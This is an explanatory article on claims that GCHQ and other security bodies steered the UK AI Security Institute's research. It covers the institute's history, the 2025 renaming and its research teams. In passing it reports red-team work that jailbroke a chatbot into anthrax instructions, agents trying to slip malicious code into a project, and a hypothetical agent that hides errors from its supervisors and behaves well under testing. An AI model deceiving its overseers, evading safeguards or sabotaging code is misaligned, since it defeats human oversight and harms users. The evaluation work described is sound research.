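# Critiques of signals-agency influence on government AI safety research

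## The agencies, the institutes and the ties between them

Britain and Canada each run a government institute that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Each country also has a signals agency, an intelligence agency that intercepts communications and usually defends its own country's networks. Critics argue that intelligence and defence bodies have gained too much influence over what the institutes study and publish. Some critics name the signals agencies, but many object more broadly to a turn towards national security, in which the signals agencies are only one part of the problem. The organisations are easy to confuse because some are part of others, and because the British institute has changed its name, parent department and director since 2023.

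### What a signals agency does

A signals agency collects phone calls, emails, and radio and satellite traffic, most of it foreign. Its analysts break the encryption where they can, pick out what matters and report it to ministers, the armed forces and other agencies. Staff who break into other countries' networks also learn how to keep intruders out, so governments often have the same agency protect the state's own systems.

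Britain's signals agency is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Its defensive, public-facing part is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and public bodies on protecting their systems. Outsiders easily take the NCSC for a separate body because it has its own name and publishes its own guidance. Canada has the same arrangement, with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre) inside the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). An AI institute that works with the NCSC therefore has a tie to GCHQ. That tie may be limited to the defensive side, though, and working with people who secure networks raises different objections from working with people who break into them.

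### AISI and its Canadian counterpart

The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute.

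*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said AISI would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on making them safer, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one in which four AISI specialists asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions.

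AISI cannot compel a company to do anything. In the founding paper, the department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not declare any system safe, and that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It tests models before release because developers let it. In April 2026, when the American company Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public over fears about hacking, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. But AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models, The New York Times reported. When a question in the House of Lords raised the idea of giving AISI binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according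 to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Because AISI has no legal powers, its influence depends on what it chooses to test and whom it tells, which is why much of the argument about outside influence concerns research priorities and publication.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 July 2026 the government announced, in the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that it would divide that department's functions among others and move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In late November, AISI's website still described it as part of the old department, but the July announcement is more reliable, and the Cabinet Office was already publishing news of AISI appointments in September.

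AISI says on its website that it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The research areas it lists include cyber misuse, alignment, control of AI systems, human influence and societal resilience.

Canada's counterpart to AISI is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. AISI announced a partnership with it in May 2024 that included ways to exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The Canadian institute's initials, CAISI, are also those of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so "the Canadian institute" is a clearer short name.

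### Four kinds of risk

Much of the criticism is about which risks AISI studies, and it relies on a few terms that people use loosely.

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, for example by following a chatbot's instructions to make anthrax. The specialists in the test above were checking how easily that could happen.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, would be misaligned if it slipped malicious code into a public software project when nobody wanted it to. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), a bulletin from a professional body for accountants, reports that AISI's testers saw agents attempt to insert malicious code into an open project.

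Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. An example would be a system that copied itself onto other computers and worked around every attempt to shut it down. The founding paper proposed testing for the abilities such a system would need, including deceiving its operators and replicating without help.

Societal harms come from ordinary use at scale, and include discrimination, misinformation and effects on work. If an employer's chatbot gives worse careers advice to women than to men, the harm grows with the number of users, even though nobody has attacked the system and it may be working roughly as designed.

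These categories overlap. The founding paper lists persuasion twice, once among the abilities that might help a malicious actor and again among the effects on society. AISI has since studied how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions. That work could count as security research or as research on societal harms, and anyone measuring AISI's priorities has to decide which.

### Advice: the 2023 board

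The earliest public tie to GCHQ is a seat on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a government statement of 19 September, lists Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, among the seven advisers. Two others held national security posts: Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The rest were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who had chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, who became vice-chair.

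The Frontier AI Taskforce explained in its first progress report, published that month, that several risks from frontier systems touched on national security, so it wanted a board with both AI researchers and people from that field. The minister went a little further in a statement to Parliament, saying the advisers would "guide and shape the Taskforce's work".

That phrase is probably the strongest official wording in support of the claim that GCHQ influenced the research agenda from the start. However, it applies equally to Bengio and Christiano, and Christiano came from an organisation with alignment in its name. The board's membership is evidence that GCHQ's director had regular access to the people setting up the institute, but only weak evidence that the agency pushed them towards one set of risks.

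The board carried over when the taskforce became AISI in November 2023, and AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, thanked Keast-Butler and Collins by name in the May 2024 progress report. It is unclear what happened to the board after that. In November 2026, AISI's published leadership page listed a chair and a vice-chair but no advisory board.

### Partnership: the NCSC, a shared laboratory and a defence laboratory

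AISI's links to the security services predate its change of name. The government wrote in the founding paper that the institute would use the expertise of the defence and national security community to assess risks in that field. Peter Kyle (2025), then the secretary of state responsible for AISI, later named three of the partners in a letter of 24 February 2025 to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee.

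One was the NCSC, whose expertise AISI would build on. This is the direct link to a signals agency, but Kyle gave no details of it, such as staff numbers, joint projects or who decides what.

Another was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research organisation of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle was more specific here, writing that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess advanced AI's dual-use scientific capabilities, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Dstl is not part of GCHQ, so criticism of its work with AISI concerns defence influence and does not apply to GCHQ without further evidence.

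The remaining partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), is a joint venture that the government announced at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead* reports that it started with £8.22 million of public money and an invitation to industry to add more. The minister who launched it said the laboratory would assess how AI affects national security. He also spoke of the opportunities AI gives intelligence agencies to "collect, analyse, and produce more useful intelligence", so the signals agencies' interest in AI extended beyond defence.

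According to Plexal, a company that belongs to LASR, the other partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and two government departments. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists GCHQ and the NCSC but not AISI or Dstl. The difference may be due to carelessness, but it leaves some doubt about how central AISI is to LASR. Shared membership gives GCHQ and AISI a place to work together but does not by itself give either authority over the other.

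Kyle also put the list before Parliament on the same day, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He wrote there that AISI "will partner" with these bodies, whereas the letter had described some of the collaboration as already under way. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home office, the interior ministry, giving AISI another security tie that does not involve GCHQ.

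### Staff and leadership

A GCHQ official ran AISI for most of a year. Its founding director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 Ilott became interim director general for AI in the science department. This was a more senior job, and he kept responsibility for AISI, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as AISI's interim director in September. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he has also run an AI research laboratory and provided crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents.

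The public learned of the appointment from Transformer, a specialist news site, which published *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* after AISI confirmed the news in response to its enquiry in October 2025. Transformer thought the choice appeared to cement AISI's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read it as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. Both made these judgements within weeks of Beaumont's arrival, before there was any research record under him to examine. Beaumont's own statement to Transformer was about building evidence and resisting "false certainty". In May 2026, still interim director, he told The New York Times that a major fear was the way the technology mimics human behaviour,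 which is a different concern from cyber attack.

In June 2026 the government advertised for a permanent director of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's advertisement, *Director AISI*, is one of the more informative public documents on how it deals with the intelligence agencies. The director would lead AISI's engagement with the national security community and act as a trusted contact on "highly sensitive issues". On paper, the director would share responsibility for strategy with a chief research officer of equal rank, who would lead on scientific direction. Together they would run an organisation of about 200 people that included "national security functions". The post required "security check" clearance (official permission to see classified information after vetting), a lower level than GCHQ requires of its own staff.

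Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont as director in August 2026, and Beaumont returned to a previous position at GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). UKTN gave no reason for the change beyond Beaumont's departure, and AISI, in its statement, only thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth". The most likely explanation is that an interim appointment ended once the government had found a permanent director. It is unclear whether de Zoete was chosen through the June competition. Beaumont's move from GCHQ to AISI and back looks much like a secondment, a temporary loan of staff, although neither UKTN nor his official biography describes it as one.

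De Zoete's published career is in politics and technology. He advised the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's report on his part-time return to government in March 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). He also founded a company that helped households with their bills, and he helped set up AISI as the prime minister's AI adviser. Nate Burnikell joined the new top team at the same time, as chief strategy officer. He had worked on safety in the original taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to the government's biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

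Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that shares only its name with the taskforce of 2023. By November AISI's list of leaders had two research directors, one with a laboratory at Oxford and the other formerly of Google DeepMind, and no chief research officer, so the division of labour in the June advertisement may no longer have applied. AISI described de Zoete and Burnikell as its directors when they wrote to the prime minister at the end of that month (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

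The claim that a GCHQ man runs AISI was therefore true from September 2025 until August 2026 but is now out of date. Links below the level of director are harder to trace. The New York Times reported that AISI draws its staff partly from British intelligence agencies, without saying how many. AISI's own description is narrower. It says its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience in the national security community, while its technical staff have experience in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. If that is accurate, former intelligence officials are more likely to handle AISI's relations with government than to design its experiments, though a strategy team can strongly influence which experiments AISI runs.

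### What the public does not know

AISI and the government have not announced how many people are on loan from GCHQ or the NCSC, or how many used to work there. They also have not said whether either body can propose, approve or block a research project, whether the advisory board still meets, or what it has recommended. The New York Times found that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, but AISI and the government have not specified which results go only to the agencies. The ties on record show contact and cooperation but not control, though too little is public to rule control out.

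Critics argue that the security services' involvement narrows public research towards misuse and cyber attack, brings secrecy, and pushes aside alignment and societal harms. Few of them single out GCHQ. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), from the American research group AI Now Institute, criticised the partnership with Dstl and the use of frontier AI in defence. The defenders' main argument dates from the founding paper, in which the government wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. On that view, an institute that kept its distance from the intelligence agencies could not properly test a model's most dangerous capabilities.

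## The 2025 renaming and how agency influence could be shown

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Several critics treat the change as evidence that national security now sets the institute's research agenda. But the new name may or may not reflect a change of direction, and even a real change might have had nothing to do with GCHQ.

### Safety, security and a model that deceives its operator

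Safety work is meant to prevent harm whatever its cause, while security work is meant to stop an adversary, someone who intends harm and changes tactics when a defence gets in the way. For example, an engineer who checks an aircraft's wing for cracks is doing safety work, and a guard who screens the passengers is doing security work. The guard has to consider that a smuggler may switch airports to avoid screening, but the engineer doesn't have to worry that a crack will move to avoid inspection.

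The line between safety and security is harder to draw with AI. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classes unintended system failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, but treats misuse as something that could be either. Someone who extracts anthrax instructions from a chatbot is plainly an adversary, though the harm also depends on the model failing to behave as its developer intended. The International AI Safety Report, a research survey led by Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use as a safety problem. In Chinese the question hardly arises in this form, because one word, *anquan*, covers both ideas. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the renaming of AISI to show Chinese engineers that the two English words mean different things.

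A model that deceives its own operator is an even harder case. Suppose a company has an AI agent keep its accounts, and the agent hides a mistake from the staff who supervise it. This looks like a safety failure, because nobody has attacked the company and the fault presumably lies in how the developer trained the model. But like an adversary, the agent conceals things and might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Engineers can normally assume that the object they are testing does not react to the test, but they cannot assume that here. Network security staff are used to this problem, because they have to plan for trusted employees who secretly work against them.

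The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology treated such deception as a loss-of-control problem in 2023 and wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". AISI now divides the problem between alignment research and control research, which studies how people can oversee a system that is already somewhat misaligned. Control research is close to ordinary security work because it assumes the agent is untrustworthy and tries to limit the damage. Alignment research is closer to engineering because it looks for the cause of the fault.

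Studying deceptive models therefore fits the ordinary meaning of "security" in an institute's name. The risk is that the institute concentrates on containing these models and neglects research into why training produces them. A critic who says that the security agenda pushes alignment aside needs to show that this research shrank or failed to grow.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the usual theory of how governments come to treat something as a security threat, a process called securitisation. It starts when someone with authority, often a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state. The speaker argues that ordinary politics cannot deal with the threat and calls for exceptional measures. An audience, such as parliament,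 the public or other officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the government can do things it could not have justified before.

The COVID-19 pandemic is an example. In 2020 ministers told the public that a virus threatened many lives, and most people accepted orders to stay at home that would have seemed absurd a few months earlier. Other diseases kill large numbers of people every year without any such orders. Under the theory, a threat can be real, but its size alone does not decide whether a government treats it as a security matter. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) calls security "a socially constructed status".

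In AISI's case, the theory highlights a change in what the government said it was protecting. In its 2023 founding paper, the department gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity". When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, he spoke mostly of British citizens, their way of life and the country's sovereignty. Humanity was still a concern, since he also called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", but he gave the nation priority.

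The exceptional measures are mostly missing, though. Kyle did not ask for powers to block a dangerous model, and he assured his audience that AISI's tests were "not a barrier to market access". The closest he came was saying that the government would share some test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Under the original theory, AISI is at most a case of partial securitisation. Later scholars have argued that an issue can also become a security matter through routine, as officials set up joint teams and share data without anyone making a dramatic speech. That version fits AISI better but is much harder to test, because there may be no single decision to examine.

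Guo and Zhang's own study is a reason not to read too much into a word. They measured which terms appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The top term was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They did not study Britain, but if three governments can mean such different things by one word, a government can also change the word without changing much of what it does.

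A few weeks after the renaming, Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the securitisation of AI is not inevitable, though some writers treat it as such. He describes a spectrum from consumer electronics to the Manhattan Project, and says a technology moves towards the Manhattan Project end when decisions pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national security services. He thought a fast move would be difficult in the United States, his main subject, because private investors were already funding AI development, competition between companies was driving it forward, and the politicians then in power disliked both public spending and interference with the technology industry. He also thought that general AI models had little military value compared with their economic value, a judgement about the systems of early 2025 that has held up less well than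 his other points.

Leicht thinks securitisation is driven partly by predictions that it is coming. AI companies, defence contractors and safety advocates all have reason to make that prediction. Becoming close to government can protect AI companies from new competitors, defence contractors want contracts, and safety advocates want a message that conservative politicians will listen to. Others then change their own plans to fit, and Leicht jokes about the result: "Quick, rename the safety institute!" He offers no evidence about how the British decision came about, but his account matters for the charge against GCHQ because it describes how an institute could drift towards security without any intelligence agency asking it to.

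### What Peter Kyle announced

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The government published it as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He began with AI's economic promise, then turned to its dangers, including state-backed hackers using AI to write malicious code and criminals who had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials in a live video call. He said he was renaming the institute to bring it "into line with what most people would expect" of such a body.

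Kyle said that AISI's staff were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. In his letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, he wrote that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations use AI responsibly.

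Kyle kept chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as subjects, the last two for the new criminal misuse team. He also raised risks other than misuse. In Munich, he said AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". In the letter, he cited Bengio's report for the warning that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He repeated the warning in a written statement to Parliament that day, adding that AISI would be "critical to this mission".

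Readers of the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, would have missed this, because it covers weapons, cyber attacks and crime but does not mention loss of control. That omission may explain one of the sharper early criticisms. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, complained that AISI would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The comparison is a good argument against a pure misuse agenda, but that is not the agenda Kyle had described in Munich.

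The government also said that little had changed, although officials wrote in the press release of a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute with a new team. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the same release. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security", and in the written statement Kyle called the new name a better reflection of the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

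The 2023 record does not support the claim of complete continuity either. When it launched AISI, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The founding paper listed societal impacts among its four early evaluation priorities and named techniques for finding bias in training data as a possible research project. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, compared the launch promise with the new press release and called the difference a significant departure.

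ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, was unimpressed for the opposite reason, arguing that AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, so dropping bias and disinformation made little practical difference. Both readings can be right, since Kyle narrowed the institute's official purpose but may have removed work it was hardly doing.

### The four claims behind the charge of influence

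Critics who say that the signals agencies changed AISI's research are claiming that the agencies prefer a certain agenda, that they have channels to press for it, that AISI's research moved toward it, and that this would not have happened without the agencies. All four claims must be true for the criticism to hold, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

GCHQ plausibly prefers some AI research to other research, because any agency that defends networks needs to know what AI can do for an attacker. Kyle said in Munich that AISI was building on the NCSC's expertise on this question. But neither GCHQ nor the NCSC has published what it wants AISI to study, so critics have to infer the preference from the agency's job. It is reasonable to infer that GCHQ wants research on cyber attacks. The case that it wants less work on alignment is much weaker, because an intelligence agency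 that hopes to use AI systems has good reason to care whether they follow instructions.

GCHQ did have channels for influence. Its director sat on the advisory board from 2023, the NCSC is a partner, and one of the agency's officials later ran AISI. But other interests had similar channels. The Frontier AI Taskforce report that named the board also announced partnerships with nonprofit groups that studied whether AI systems could copy themselves and escape human control. The two founders of another nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, were to join on secondment and develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. If access were enough to shape an agenda, that work should have prospered too.

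Whether the agenda changed depends on the starting date. The government and ITIF say it hardly changed, while Jackson dates the change to February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of AI governance, counts two shifts in fifteen months, with the institute narrowing towards national security before the new name made the change formal. The official changes are also weaker evidence of GCHQ influence than the word "security" suggests. Cyber attacks had been in the remit since 2023. The institute added a crime team in partnership with the Home Office and dropped bias as a subject, and a signals agency has no obvious stake in either change.

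The last claim, that the agenda would not have changed without the agencies, matters most and has the least evidence. The timing of events gives some help in assessing it. GCHQ's director was advising the institute in late 2023, when its official remit was at its broadest, so her presence did not prevent the government from promising work on bias and misinformation. Adam Beaumont arrived from GCHQ in September 2025, seven months after the renaming, so he cannot have caused it as AISI's director. If the two events are connected, ministers more plausibly chose a security institute first and then looked for someone with a security background to run it.

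The order of events rules out the possibility that a GCHQ official took over and changed the agenda, but the agency could still have influenced it in less visible ways. Advice can take a long time to have an effect, and advice rejected in 2023 might have been accepted in 2024. If *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is right that the narrowing began before the renaming, it probably happened while GCHQ's director was on the board.

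Similar changes outside Britain make it less likely that GCHQ was decisive in the British renaming. *Position* (2026), a paper about whether testing can support the safety claims that governments ask for, notes that the United States replaced its own AI Safety Institute in 2025. It also notes that the international summits went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It holds that each shift had an independent cause, though all moved attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. GCHQ did not run the American institute or name the summits. The comparison is weaker evidence about security agencies in general, because the United States has powerful ones of its own.

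### Other explanations for the change

One explanation is that ministers wanted the change. Kyle said "I am renaming", and he wrote to Onwurah that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. No law prevented this, because ministers had created AISI without legislation. The Labour government, which had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, also had growth as a central aim. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that security and innovation "go hand in hand". An institute that dealt with threats from criminals and hostile states suited that argument better than one that might criticise ordinary commercial products.

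Journalists first attributed the renaming to Britain's relations with Washington. Axios (2025) reported the coming change on 13 February, days after US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the new name as part of a strategy to align better with the United States. Britain had also refused to sign the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, although the government denied that this had to do with American policy, according to Jackson.

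Vance's speech alone is unlikely to have been the cause, because a few days is very little time to plan a new team with the Home Office and prepare an announcement for Munich. British ministers had more likely been preparing for the new American administration for some time. They could also see where Congress was heading, since a committee had approved a bill the year before for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", a name without the word "safety".

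Kyle's exclusion of "freedom of speech" supports this reading. The founding paper had not included freedom of speech among the institute's evaluation priorities, so he was ruling out work the institute had never set out to do. The exclusion makes more sense as reassurance to American conservatives, many of whom suspected that AI safety was a cover for policing opinions, than as a research decision. The Center for AI Policy similarly wrote that, for some people, the term "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". This reading is an inference from wording and timing, though, and no British official has said that Washington was the reason for the change.

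Kyle's explanation was that the risks had grown. He told the Munich audience that the capabilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over eighteen months. AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every model it tested. On this account, an institute with no links to any intelligence agency would have made the same change, because its results would have justified it. The argument explains the emphasis on weapons and hacking well, although the figures he chose were about science and safeguards, not hacking. It does not explain why the institute had to drop bias. More capable models reach more people and make more decisions about them, so the case for studying discrimination was getting stronger over the same period.

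AI companies may also have shaped the agenda through what they agree to share. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses AISI access to a model. A company has some reason to welcome a test for biological weapons, since the government has secret knowledge that the company lacks. It has less reason to hand over its training data so that officials can look for bias. An institute that relies on voluntary access will tend to study what companies let it study, which would narrow its research in much the way critics describe, even without pressure from GCHQ.

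There is no direct evidence that a company asked for the change of remit. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported the renaming together with an agreement between the government and Anthropic. One press release announced both, which invites suspicion. But the agreement was about using AI in public services and science, and a different part of government, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated it.

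Of these explanations, a ministerial decision made partly with Washington in mind best accounts for the date, the new name and the subjects Kyle excluded. Rising AI capability accounts for much of the emphasis on weapons and cyber attack. GCHQ may well have encouraged the change, and the NCSC's expertise made a security agenda easier to carry out, but the public record about February 2025 can be explained without pressure from the agency.

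### The Alan Turing Institute

Five months later Kyle turned to another research body, the Alan Turing Institute, and this time his actions were much better documented. The institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is older than AISI and does broader research, covering health and the environment as well as security. It receives public money but has its own board of trustees.

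In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, that defence and national security projects should form "a core" of its activities and that it should strengthen its relationships with the "security, defence, and intelligence communities" (UKTN, 2025). Work outside defence "would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he also suggested overhauling its leadership and made further investment depend on "delivery of the vision".

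Gurr was slightly reluctant at first, writing in a letter seen by the BBC that defence should not be the "sole focus" of the institute's research, according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. He and the chief executive, Jean Innes, formally replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" work on defence and national security and build closer relationships with those communities "at executive and board level", as the Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports. They would keep important work on health and the environment where it served the government's aims and the interests of their private and charitable funders. The Stack adds that they had set up a working group of government officials and institute staff that would meet regularly.

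Soon afterwards, in September, Innes stepped down. The board hired a former Royal Air Force commodore to advise on defence work, and the institute announced a programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyber attack. It closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. In April 2026 UKRI, the government's main research funder, recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" in its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The next chief executive, George Williamson, came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), the government's centre for national security engineering, which is separate from GCHQ despite the similar name.

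Kyle's pressure on the Turing is far better documented than anything GCHQ may have done at AISI. The record includes a written demand tied to funding and a written promise to comply. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd confirmed for the government that Kyle had proposed changes to shift the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability (Lloyd, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

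Even so, most of the cuts seem to have been coming before Kyle's letter, though he may have influenced which projects survived and what replaced them. The institute was already in trouble. At the end of 2024, 93 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders, and an official review that year had called for changes in how it was run. In April 2025, three months before Kyle wrote, its chief scientist said that it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects. That would mean dropping 82, slightly more than the 78 that Computer Weekly later attributed to Kyle's intervention. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, suspected that the institute's problems were part of the reason for the turn to defence. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* he objected to using defence as "cover for broader institutional failure".

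The Alan Turing Institute's shift towards defence and security was only partial. In the summer of 2026 it still listed climate among its purposes, alongside defence, national security and the protection of infrastructure.

The comparison with the Turing shows that a minister could push a research body towards security without an intelligence agency appearing in the correspondence. A similar trail might not exist at AISI. Kyle had to write to the Turing because its trustees could refuse him, but AISI was part of his own department, so he could simply instruct it. GCHQ also seldom publishes its advice. The lack of a letter from the agency is therefore weak evidence that it applied no pressure. Much better evidence of pressure would be a draft research plan that changed after GCHQ commented on it, board minutes, or the account of a researcher whose project the agency had opposed.

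## Cyber misuse and alignment in the British research agenda

No public document shows GCHQ asking AISI to change its research, so critics have to argue from the research itself. They charge that AISI has narrowed its work to misuse, above all cyber attacks, and that it has sidelined alignment. Critics usually make these charges together, but either could be true alone. For example, an institute that dropped its work on discrimination and spent the money on research into both hacking and alignment would have a narrower agenda but do more alignment work.

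### Four ways to measure an agenda

Narrowing could show up in an institute's spending, staffing, publications or the attention that ministers give to its subjects. These measures can easily conflict. A cyber range, a simulated computer network where researchers can test attacks without harming real systems, requires engineers and a lot of computing, whereas a mathematician working on alignment theory mostly needs a salary. An institute could therefore spend far more on cyber without considering it more important. Staff numbers leave out research that the institute pays universities to do. Publications leave out secret work, which is more likely to involve weapons tests than mathematical proofs. Ministers tend to talk about recent events.

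It also matters whether a critic means alignment's share of the work or the amount of it. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* put the technical team at just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. If, hypothetically, 5 of the original 30 worked on alignment and 12 of the 100 do today, alignment research would have more than doubled while its share fell from 17% to 12%, so both sides could claim to be right.

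The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its budget on its *About* page as a single sum of £66 million a year and does not say how it divides its money or staff among its teams. Nobody outside government can therefore tell whether cyber research has grown at alignment's expense in money or staff, the two measures that matter most. The remaining evidence is AISI's published agenda, its list of outputs, one large grant programme and what ministers have said and done.

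### The teams and what they study

The AI Security Institute's fullest public account of its priorities is *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, three months after the institute was renamed. Of the eleven areas of work it covers, four are mainly about misuse: cyber attacks, crime, dual-use science, and the safeguards meant to stop people misusing models. Three are about loss of control and alignment, two are about effects on people and society, and two are about better testing methods in general.

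The cyber misuse team works with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify how attackers could use AI to do serious harm, such as attacking critical infrastructure. By May 2025 it had built more than 80 automated tests. It also had experts probe models by hand, because the automated tests often missed what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. The team planned to build cyber ranges and to compare novices who had an AI model with novices who had only the internet. Some of its work is for defenders, including research on how to give them access to AI capabilities that attackers lack.

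The criminal misuse team, which Peter Kyle announced together with the AI Security Institute's new name, started with a fairly simple test. The institute and other parts of government wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement and gave them to a range of models. Another model then graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. The institute acknowledged that the test measures whether a model will help a criminal but not whether the help would work.

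The safeguards team attacks the protections that developers build into their models and suggests improvements. Using a set of tests called AgentHarm, it found that leading models were "surprisingly compliant" with malicious requests even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards. AISI left the dual-use science team's methods and plans out of the agenda, and said it could not publish the full scope of its research because the work is sensitive. AISI's misuse work is therefore probably larger than it looks from outside.

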